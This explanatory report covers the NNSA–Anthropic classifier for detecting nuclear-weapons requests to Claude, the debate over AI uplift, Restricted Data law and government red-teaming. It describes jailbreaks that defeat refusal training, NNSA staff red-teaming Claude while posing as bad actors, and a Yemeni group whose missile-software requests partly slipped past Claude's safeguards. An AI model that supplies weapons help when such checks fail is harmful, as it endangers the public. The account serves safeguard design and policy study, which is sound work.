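# How nuclear security agencies and AI companies build classifiers against nuclear weapons misuse

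## The nuclear agency, the AI companies and the purpose of a classifier

A nuclear misuse classifier is a program that labels conversations with an AI system as "concerning" or "benign", depending on whether the user appears to want help with a nuclear weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, developed one with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, after NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude.

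Nearly everything publicly known about this classifier comes from Anthropic or from reporters it spoke to. NNSA has described its part only in general terms, and Anthropic did not disclose what the agency's early tests found.

### The agency and its laboratories

Congress established NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. Its predecessors include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency keeps the US warhead stockpile working, supplies the Navy with reactors, responds to nuclear emergencies and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials for them. NNSA (2024) counted more than 65,000 federal and contract employees, most of whom work for contractors.

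The agency requested $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, of which $27.44 billion would go to weapons and $2.39 billion to nonproliferation and counterterrorism combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The agency's work with AI companies falls under nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

The weapons expertise is mostly at three laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California are the design laboratories, responsible for the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia, with its main sites in Albuquerque and Livermore, develops the non-nuclear components. Contractors run all three, and the agency supervises them through field offices, according to NNSA's *Locations*. People at these laboratories are among the few in the country who must know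 how a nuclear weapon works to do their jobs, so they are the obvious people to judge what an AI model has got right. Anthropic credits "DOE national laboratories" as co-developers of the classifier but does not name them.

Two NNSA offices divide the work of countering nuclear terrorism and proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that lack them). The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation deals mainly with materials and trade. It removes plutonium and highly enriched uranium from civilian sites abroad, helps border forces catch smugglers, and reviews export licenses. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation deals with weapons and the people who might build or steal them. It manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which searches for and disables nuclear devices, and houses the Nuclear Threat Science group. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism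 and Counterproliferation*, that group studies devices terrorists might improvise, the weapons of proliferating states, and stockpile weapons no longer under a state's control.

The agency's counterterrorism office is responsible for AI testing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists Nuclear Threat Science as the agency's lead on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction, with technical support from five national laboratories. The department wants the office to keep experts who can evaluate what the most capable ("frontier") AI models know about nuclear and radiological matters. It asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $148 million to $200 million. That budget also covers experiments on materials and assessments of new reactors, and the department gives no separate figure for AI, so the increase is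 weak evidence of how much AI testing goes on.

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, which gave the Department of Energy (DOE) 120 days to seek the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. DOE was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). DOE's *AI* page now describes the department as leading such tests, through NNSA, for the whole US government.

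NNSA also uses AI to speed up simulations of aging warheads, and it has announced that Los Alamos runs frontier models on its Venado supercomputer for national security work. One office of an agency can buy a model as a tool while another tests it for danger. These two relationships need different safeguards, and the classifier is meant only to guard against misuse by outsiders.

### How an assistant answers, and where a classifier can sit

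An AI assistant such as Claude runs on a large language model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that the developer has adjusted by training on enormous amounts of text. When someone types a question, called a prompt, the company's software joins it to the earlier turns of the conversation and usually to some standing instructions. From this text, the model computes a likely next fragment, which is a word or part of one. The software adds the fragment to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a signal to stop. The procedure does not include looking up whether a topic is allowed.

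Developers therefore train the model to decline some requests. The model generates a refusal by the same process as any other answer, and the training that makes refusals likely can fail. Some users find wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets the model to answer anyway. Anthropic concedes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

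A classifier is a separate program that runs beside the model. Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. Both sort messages into wanted and unwanted, but Anthropic's classifiers are more complex. *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that they are themselves Claude models, either given special instructions or trained further to detect one kind of violation. Several can run at the same time while the main conversation continues. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies share safety practices, also treats classifiers and model training as different kinds of safeguard. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists training and refusals separately from the monitoring of inputs and outputs. A companion document, *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around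 it.

The classifier's label and Claude's refusal come from different programs, so either can occur without the other. If someone asks for weapons help twenty times and Claude refuses every time, they have learned nothing from Claude, but the company may still want to know about that account. If a jailbreak does get an answer out of the model, the classifier gives the company another chance to notice.

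The company can run a classifier on the user's prompt or on the model's answer, and this choice determines what the classifier can catch. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, which is the best time to prevent harm. But the check is based only on the question, and a bland question can lead to a detailed answer. A classifier on the answer checks the text the user would receive. Because the answer arrives in fragments, the classifier can score it as it grows and cut it off partway. But the user is waiting, and running a large classifier on every answer would be slow and expensive.

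The remaining option is to review stored conversations later. This leaves time to run a bigger model and to compare several conversations from one account, but the user has already received the answer. Companies can combine the approaches. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes doing so for the uses that concern it most. It uses real-time classifiers for blocking and more powerful "offline" ones to search for attempted jailbreaks. For a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic has also used a model to summarize activity and then summarize the summaries, so that human reviewers can find users whose behavior looks harmful only when taken as a whole.

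It is not entirely clear whether the nuclear classifier examines only the user's prompt or more of the conversation. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote of detecting concerning "queries" in real time, which suggests the prompt, but elsewhere of "conversations" and "exchanges", which suggests more. Either way, the classifier depends on Anthropic running Claude on computers it controls, where it can examine the conversations. A person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without a classifier.

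### Flagging and blocking

A classifier only produces a label, so someone has to decide what to do with it. The main choice is between flagging the conversation for review and blocking the model's answer. Some measures fall between the two. Anthropic can use what it calls response steering to change how Claude interprets and responds to a suspicious prompt during the conversation.

A company can tolerate many more false alarms from a classifier that flags requests for review than from one that blocks them. If the classifier wrongly flags a nuclear engineering student's homework question, a reviewer spends time on it and the student loses some privacy, but the student probably never finds out. A wrong block would keep the student from finishing the homework. However, a correct flag may come too late to keep the information from the user, although the company can still close the account.

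In August 2025, Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards that flagged conversations for further review. The company said it monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", without giving the figure, and did not mention stopping answers. Some press accounts were less precise. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the tool could "block" concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Anthropic had made neither claim, and the second contradicts the classifier's purpose, because NNSA and Anthropic wanted it to leave discussions of nuclear energy alone.

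### Why nuclear questions are hard to sort

Leaving legitimate users alone is difficult because nuclear knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and military ends. Reactors and bombs both release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Reactor engineering students have to learn how a chain reaction sustains itself and what happens to fuel inside a reactor, and a would-be weapons builder would start with much of the same material. A filter that reacted to words like "uranium" or "fission" would mostly flag students.

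Medical isotope production is a less familiar example. Hospitals in the United States use technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, in more than 40,000 procedures a day, including heart stress tests and cancer scans. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, and producers historically made most of the world's supply with highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear explosive. According to NNSA, which helped producers make the change, all the major plants had switched to processes that don't use it by 2023. Before then, medical isotope specialists had ordinary reasons to ask about a material that belongs near the top of any list of warning signs. Engineers who convert research reactors to less dangerous fuel still do, because they have to discuss highly enriched uranium to plan its replacement.

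NNSA has long reviewed applications to export sensitive equipment and technology, and it plans about 10,000 of these technical reviews for fiscal year 2027. Each one assesses whether an item with a legitimate use might end up in a weapons program. A classifier is meant to make a similar assessment of conversations, but with less information. An export application identifies a buyer and a stated purpose, while a chat may contain only a few lines from a stranger who may be falsely claiming to be a student.

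Anthropic says that a system that is too cautious might refuse legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering, while one that is too permissive could help somebody with bad intentions. The purpose of the classifier is to make fewer of both errors than a blunt rule could, so somebody has to say which details separate a weapons inquiry from a civilian one.

### Why the agency and the company need each other

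An AI company cannot easily judge whether a model's answer comes close to a working weapon. Anthropic's staff can compare Claude's answers with textbooks, but the information they would need to make that judgment is largely secret. Anthropic says the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard for a private firm to evaluate alone. When the testing first became public, Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's work on national security policy, said in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that the federal government had "unique expertise" for evaluating certain risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that her agency was "uniquely situated" to help.

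The agency does not run Claude. It can test a model that a company gives it, but the company controls the safeguards on the public version and holds users' conversations with it. Anthropic also has to protect those users' privacy, so it cannot simply send their chats to the government. The government also does not lead in AI as it once led in supercomputing. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that Washington "can no longer set the pace". He was talking about buying technology, but his remark applies at least as well to safety testing, where the agency has to examine whatever the companies build next.

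The agency judges which subjects are dangerous, and the company turns that judgment into a program that it runs on its own traffic. The arrangement is voluntary. The company had a commercial interest as well as a safety one, because it was seeking government business at the time. Axios noted that Anthropic had announced a partnership to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies only a week before it disclosed the nuclear testing. The testing was still real, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Anthropic about how well the safeguard works.

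Anthropic dates the start of its partnership with NNSA to April 2024. The public learned of the work on November 14, 2024, when Axios reported that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April and that a pilot program covering the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet would run through February 2025. A limited rollout of the classifier followed on August 21, 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported it the same day. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over limits on its military use (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications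 for NNSA*, 2026). By June, some US agencies were working with Anthropic again, to find weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

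## Whether an AI model could help someone make a nuclear weapon

Anthropic and NNSA built their classifier on the assumption that an AI model might give someone real help in making a nuclear weapon. They have published little evidence for this assumption, and people who study the question disagree about it. Some doubt that a commercial model contains any dangerous information. Others accept that it might, but think the main obstacle to making a bomb is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't provide.

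### Uplift, and for whom

Specialists call this kind of help "uplift", meaning the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available sources would give. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth.

The uplift a model gives depends on what the user already had, so nobody can judge it from a transcript alone. People who might want a nuclear weapon differ enormously in what they start with. A model that correctly repeats a page of a physics textbook gives almost no uplift, because the user could have opened the book, but one that reads two hundred papers and picks out the few that matter may give a good deal, even if every paper was in a public library.

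Weapons designers in the nine nuclear-armed states already have the material, the secret data and experienced colleagues, so AI can mostly save them time. For example, in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Brandon Williams described how the U.S. weapons laboratories used a commercial frontier model to design Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a warhead would meet in flight. Engineers gave the model their specifications, and it generated thousands of options. Supercomputer simulations narrowed these down, and people made the final choice. Aires Tide is not a weapon, but Williams expects the same approach to ease a shortage of engineering talent in building complex systems.

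A state that wants its first nuclear weapon may have money, engineers and civilian nuclear plants, but it still has to produce weapons-usable material. That requires large facilities, which the state usually has to hide.

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organization, has none of this. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, consider it virtually inconceivable that such a group could produce its own nuclear material. It would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief.

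The case for a knowledge filter, meaning any safeguard that tries to keep weapons-relevant information from users, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models can supply knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons, or assemble it from scattered sources.
2. Lack of that knowledge is holding back some of the people who want a nuclear weapon.
3. A filter keeps the knowledge from them.

Anthropic warns that models could "provide users with dangerous technical knowledge". A filter helps only against people who lack that knowledge, could get it from a model, and could use it.

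### What a model has to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that Claude could reveal nuclear secrets. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if that data never included such secrets, the model cannot reveal them and the classifier serves no purpose. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute.

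*Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025) also reported that Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, thought a model might combine scattered public papers into something more useful than any one of them.

Khlaaf is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen, but her conclusion also requires that no secrets have reached the public internet, where AI companies gather much of their training text, and that public information is harmless. Both assumptions are doubtful. Waterman (2006) reported for the news agency UPI that US agencies had put detailed technical documents from Iraq's former nuclear weapons program online. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper using only public information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information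 Technology Policy, says the government then classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Officials evidently thought the design was worth keeping secret even though its sources were public. Stephenson was worried about the same kind of assembly from public sources, which a model can read much faster than a student can.

Khlaaf also objected in October 2025 that language models fail at basic mathematics, which no longer holds a year later. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, each with an answer that a solver could check but not guess or look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring fields considerably longer. The researchers gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents, which are models with tools such as web search and code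 execution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. In several cases where Astra at first seemed wrong, the experts rechecked and found the mistake in their own solution.

Both models still solved 46 with web search off. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, most of which the researchers had not supplied, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The experts often wrote a problem by taking a calculation from a recent paper and changing its conditions, so a solver had to understand the original method, rebuild it and adapt it. This is close to what Stephenson described, although none of the eleven fields in the collection is nuclear engineering or weapons physics.

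Such results are a long way from a weapon. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because somebody had already decided what to calculate and the techniques were known. In their experience, agents are still poor at changing direction when a problem is too hard, and need human experts to guide them. A new weapons program would have to decide for itself which calculations mattered. It would lack published data on the parts that governments keep secret, and it would then have to build and test real objects. TheoPhysEval shows that models can do the mathematics, but not whether they have the particular information a weapons builder would need. NNSA's tests addressed that question, but the agency keeps the results secret.

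Williams writes that not just anyone can command an AI to design a nuclear weapon and get something useful out of it, because the laboratories' model has guardrails configured for national security work and runs on classified computers with no outside connection. These are good reasons to think outsiders cannot use NNSA's copy, but they do not show what a commercial copy would do if its safeguards failed.

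The clearest public case of a weapons program using a chatbot concerns missiles. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a group in northern Yemen that Anthropic found using Claude Code, its programming tool, in place of software engineers. The group wanted guidance software for a rocket and for longer-range missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a task, such as writing code, reviewing it or doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, according to the passage reproduced in PJ Media's *America Built the AI Engine. Our Enemies Are Using It Against Us* (2026). The group test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic had no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

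These were conventional weapons that needed no controlled nuclear material, so the case cannot show how far a nuclear program would get. But it suggests that an AI model can help a weapons program as much by doing labor as by providing secrets. The group used Claude to do work that would otherwise have required a team of engineers, and much of that work is ordinary programming.

### Whether knowledge is what holds people back

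Even a very knowledgeable AI model would add little danger if the people who want a bomb lack something other than knowledge. Bunn and Wier argue that getting the nuclear material is the most difficult part. They cite a US Department of Defense estimate that producing it accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon, and note that more than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the same task. Bunn has since told Canadian parliamentarians that he thinks making the material is well beyond the ability of any plausible terrorist group (testimony on openparliament.ca).

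Bunn and Wier were answering critics such as Karl-Heinz Kamp, who argued in 1998 that a small terrorist group could hardly manage what Iraq, with its vast resources, had failed to do. They reply that Kamp confused producing nuclear material with building a bomb from it. Iraq spent billions of dollars trying to produce the material, a step that a group with stolen material would skip. The group also would not need a weapon as safe and reliable as an air force's, since a single crude device might serve its purpose.

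Their evidence that a crude device is feasible comes partly from exercises. In the 1960s the US government asked physicists just out of graduate school, who knew nothing about weapons, to design a bomb using only unclassified information, and they succeeded. Decades later, Senator Joseph Biden asked the three US weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the material could make a crude but workable bomb, and the laboratories said yes.

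An AI model that organizes public information could help a terrorist group more than it would have helped the few young physicists for whom such information was enough in the 1960s, because they had doctorates and did not have to evade capture. Bunn and Wier refer throughout to a capable, well-organized group, and the groups that have tried seem to have fallen short of that. Al Qaeda reportedly concluded that it had wasted effort and money by relying on its own expertise to make nerve gas. Bunn and Wier, working from the sketchy information available in 2006, saw no sign that al Qaeda or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had put together the abilities needed for a nuclear bomb. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay from the same year, treats expertise as something a group must acquire along with the material, and concludes that two prominent books had greatly exaggerated the threat.

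Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a group has a one in a thousand chance of getting enough material and, once it has the material, a one in two chance of building a device that works. Its overall chance is one in two thousand. An AI adviser that made the building step certain to succeed would double that. Now suppose the group is much less skilled, and its chance of building a working device from the material is only one in fifty. The same adviser would multiply its overall chance by fifty. In both cases the overall chance ends up at one in a thousand, because the adviser doesn't improve the group's chance of getting the material.

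The scarcity of material therefore keeps the total risk low, but knowledge still matters. How much it matters depends on the skill of the groups that might one day obtain material, and Bunn and Wier wrote before a group that lacked specialists could ask an AI model for help instead.

Nuclear material is not always secure. In 2005, more than 2,300 tons of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium were stored in hundreds of buildings across more than forty countries. Bunn and Wier described the security arrangements as ranging "from excellent to appalling". By then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had documented eighteen confirmed seizures of stolen material.

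### What nuclear security experts told the AI companies

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organization, worked with the Frontier Model Forum to bring AI developers together with people who protect nuclear sites. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), written by a former IAEA nuclear security officer and an AI safety researcher, draws on two virtual meetings, in July and October, and separate consultations with experts. Participants discussed which AI capabilities would most help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, and how assessing those risks differs from assessing other risks to infrastructure. They also considered which safeguards would work best and who could apply them.

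The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes the same collaboration as a series of virtual and in-person workshops, while VCDNP mentions only the two virtual meetings and the consultations.

Both organizations' documents identify access to nuclear material as the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly contrasts this with "hazardous nuclear knowledge" and suggests that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. Lackner and Kara accept that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public, and they see this as a reason to guard the material.

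The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because both describe the same collaboration and the Forum, which represents AI companies, paid for the workshops. Participants could not get far with weapon design without secret information, so they set it aside and concentrated on the steps that come before it. They did not reach their conclusion about material by studying what AI models know about weapons. Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier's 2006 article for the claim that public information might be enough for a crude device. That view deserves weight because nuclear security specialists have long held it, but the workshops did not test it.

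Most participants thought AI would help someone attack a nuclear facility mainly at the planning stage, by gathering and combining more public technical information than most people could work through unaided. Some pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data well before the latest models. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still need to get inside. The Forum therefore says AI could accelerate existing threats.

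Lackner and Kara conclude that nuclear site operators and regulators bear most of the responsibility, partly because anyone can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model. They want operators and regulators to be more careful about what facility information becomes public and to keep in regular informal contact with AI developers.

This advice complicates the argument that a lack of material, not a lack of knowledge, stops people from making a nuclear weapon. If AI makes theft of the material even slightly easier, it weakens that obstacle. A filter that looked only for questions about weapons would miss questions about a plant's security, which often come from journalists, local residents and the plant's own contractors.

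### States that want a first weapon

Material and knowledge are harder to separate for a state, because producing the material takes a great deal of expertise. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give knowledge more weight than the Vienna participants did. They are most concerned with tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. They argue that language models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and technical manuals might guide less experienced staff through the work, and that states that once found a bomb too complicated might reconsider.

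A model cannot have read know-how that nobody wrote down, so it is not obvious how it could supply it. Khlaaf's argument is stronger here than it is for published physics. But a model might help people learn faster from their own failures. The group in Yemen tried to use Claude this way after its rocket test, though the published passage does not record whether Claude found the fault.

Allison and Herzog also discuss an opposing argument from political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is now so widespread that most states probably have people who can use it well.

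An exploratory model gives one score to technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and another to technologies that help others detect it. Detection starts ahead, 50 to 20, and improves in occasional jumps, while the proliferator's score rises smoothly and then levels off. In the model, some state attempts a secret program about once every twenty years. The chance of detection falls as the proliferator's score catches up, but never below 10 percent.

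In the mildest scenario, where the helpful technologies initially double in capability about every three years, the proliferator overtakes detection a little after the sixth year. The chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years in this scenario is 16 percent. If the technologies double every seven months, the chance is 33 percent. If states also grow bolder as their advantage widens, it rises to 76 percent.

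Allison and Herzog offer these figures as scenarios, not predictions, and they chose several of the inputs for plausibility because there is no historical precedent. The proliferator's score also combines AI with 3D printing and other tools, so the results cannot isolate the effect of a chatbot's advice. They cap that score because how much material a plant can process and the laws of physics "impose hard stops" however good the design help becomes. Even in their more worried view, a state still has to build and run the plants.

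They also count about ten technologically advanced states that fully know how to produce nuclear fuel and weapons material but have not built weapons. These states would learn little from a model. If one of them decided to build weapons, the reason would almost certainly be political.

### Which actors a filter could hinder

A filter on a public chatbot does not hinder a state that already has nuclear weapons, because the state has better information than the model and, as Aires Tide demonstrates, can run its own model.

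A state seeking its first weapon could turn to an open-weight model, though the answers would be somewhat worse. In TheoPhysEval, the two open-weight models solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems with web access, while Astra solved 49. Anthropic's misuse report suggests that some governments would still send weapons questions to an American company. The company caught a hacking operation whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage, and a user in China who was working with Claude on an anti-torpedo system intended for a Chinese defense manufacturer. So a filter might slow a secret nuclear program somewhat, especially in a poorer country with few specialists, but it is unlikely to stop one.

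Among non-state groups, a filter that withholds knowledge matters only for those that have nuclear material, or a real prospect of getting it, but lack the skill to use it. Even perfect instructions are useless to a group without material, and a group with several good physicists may not need them. Groups between these extremes are probably very rare. Still, a nuclear explosion in a city would be so destructive that an inexpensive safeguard against a rare case can be worth having, as long as it does not obstruct too many students and engineers.

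A filter that withholds nothing can still be useful if it flags conversations for review, as Anthropic's classifier did at its launch. A group that asks how to build a bomb reveals its intentions, even if it has no nuclear material and could never use the answer. A reviewer who notices could alert the authorities long before the group became dangerous. This benefit hardly depends on whether material or knowledge is the main obstacle to building a bomb.

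Such a warning has to come early, however. Anthropic found the missile builders in Yemen and banned their accounts, but PJ Media noted that they had already made a set of simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

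## Nuclear secrecy and government testing of AI models

US law bars the government's nuclear weapons specialists from sharing much of what they know with a company like Anthropic. The same law may apply to an answer from Claude, although no official helped write it.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives nuclear weapons information a legal category of its own, Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces the definition, which takes in whatever there is to know about:

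1. designing, building or using a nuclear weapon;
2. making "special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. getting energy out of that material.

Read literally, the third item would make most reactor engineering secret. Students can study it because the definition excludes the large amount of information the government has declassified. The Act requires officials to review the category continuously and release what they can without undue risk. Where information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the civilian nuclear authority and the Department of Defense decide together, and the president settles disagreements. Many separate decisions over several decades have set the boundary between open and secret information, so someone without a clearance can't tell whether a fact is secret from how dangerous it looks.

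Restricted Data is "born secret", or secret from the moment it exists, while most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The encyclopedia article *Born secret* traces the idea to the earlier Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy until officials released it. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, explain in an article for CITP, the university's technology policy center, that the source of the information makes no difference. A private company or a student can create Restricted Data without ever seeing a government document, which is how officials could classify an undergraduate's bomb design in the 1970s.

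The Act punishes people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government used that power against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. His sources were open to the public, and the government did not deny it. It argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, Robert Warren, had misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that kept the magazine from printing the article while the case went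 on.

After a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the court dismissed it as moot before reaching a final ruling. The magazine then published the article. The dismissal left open whether the born-secret doctrine would have survived an appeal on free speech grounds.

Congress took an interest in the doctrine at about the same time. A report by the House Committee on Government Operations covered Restricted Data, public research on cryptography, and secrecy orders on private inventions. In all three areas, people outside government were producing ideas that officials might want to keep secret.

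The government's argument against Morland resembles Stephenson's worry that a model might assemble something dangerous from scattered public papers. But the outcome of the case is a reason not to rely on injunctions. The order against one magazine became pointless once a second person worked out something similar. An order against one AI company could fail the same way, because several companies now have models trained on much the same public text.

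### What the doctrine could mean for a model's answers

Zhang and Henderson think the Act could well apply to text a model generates. In their view, an answer with instructions for a nuclear weapon may communicate Restricted Data even if the model derived all of it from public sources, and they see a high chance that a court would hold the developer liable. The secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could also subpoena a developer to find out what its model produces.

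To win a prosecution, the government would have to prove that the answer was Restricted Data, that the company communicated it, and that the company had the required intent or reason to believe it would cause harm. The last seems hardest to prove in ordinary cases because an AI company, unlike a magazine editor, usually hasn't read the text before it goes out.

CITP's article replies that Judge Warren did not look closely at what the editors intended. Once the government had shown that the information could do harm, he largely assumed they had reason to believe it would. A court that reasoned the same way could cite a company's own warnings. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it thought models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. Warning the public about nuclear risk may therefore strengthen the case against a company, which could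 more easily plead ignorance if it had never mentioned the subject.

This argument is an analogy from one trial judge's temporary order, which does not bind other courts. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects software and the text it generates. The article is more convincing as a reason for developers to worry about the law than as a prediction that they would lose.

The doctrine would affect open-weight models most. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company keeps its model on its own computers and can filter the answers, only particular answers would be born secret. If the company publishes a model from which anyone can extract Restricted Data, the parameters themselves might be secret, and the company could not take them back. Zhang and Henderson want the government to say in advance at what point a model raises this problem and how developers should test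 for it. A few large companies can ask officials privately, but smaller developers need a regular procedure.

The Act may also limit what states can do. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable when their models contributed to mass-casualty weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that even if the bill had become law, federal law could have overridden the parts dealing with nuclear information.

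### What OpenAI could test without secrets

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, encountered the limits of private testing when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, describes three tests of whether o1 could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. One used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, most of them related to nonproliferation. Another used harder questions about expert and tacit knowledge that was sensitive but unclassified.

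For the third test, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government. It gave them a version of o1 without the training that makes a model refuse requests, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. The specialists held 42 conversations with it and rated each one on OpenAI's risk scale. The final ratings were "low" for 32 conversations and "medium" for 10. The specialists had first rated four conversations "high", but additional experts reviewed those and lowered the ratings.

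OpenAI concluded that the finished o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. It also said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

The nine specialists may have known classified information that they could not use in their ratings. A former weapons scientist who recognizes a secret in a model's answer can't write on an unclassified form that the model got it right, because confirming it would reveal the secret. The ratings of even an honest and well-informed panel would therefore leave out the most important part of what it knows.

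OpenAI has contacts with the weapons laboratories. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models would run on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network shared with Livermore and Sandia. The laboratory mentioned earlier joint projects on AI safety and on o1's reasoning, but did not describe any test for nuclear misuse. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangers it measures before a release. The new version kept biological and chemical weapons as tracked risks but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI's public testing for nuclear risk has therefore not followed the o1 card's recommendation.

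### How NNSA tested Claude

Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. It told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

The tests needed a secure setting because they could expose secrets at several points. A specialist testing whether Claude understands a classified fact may have to include part of it in the question. Claude's answer might contain Restricted Data, which would be secret as soon as Claude generated it. The specialist's verdict is sensitive even when the question and answer both look harmless. On the public service, all three would end up on commercial computers not authorized to hold secrets.

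Inside this environment, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet by posing as people with bad intentions and trying to get dangerous information out of the models. They could compare the answers with what they knew about real weapons, which OpenAI's panel could not openly do.

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" from its findings, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic's engineers might learn, for example, that a model did worse than its predecessor on some broad measure, but not which answer caused concern. After a year of red teaming, NNSA also gave the company a list of warning signs that people without clearances could read.

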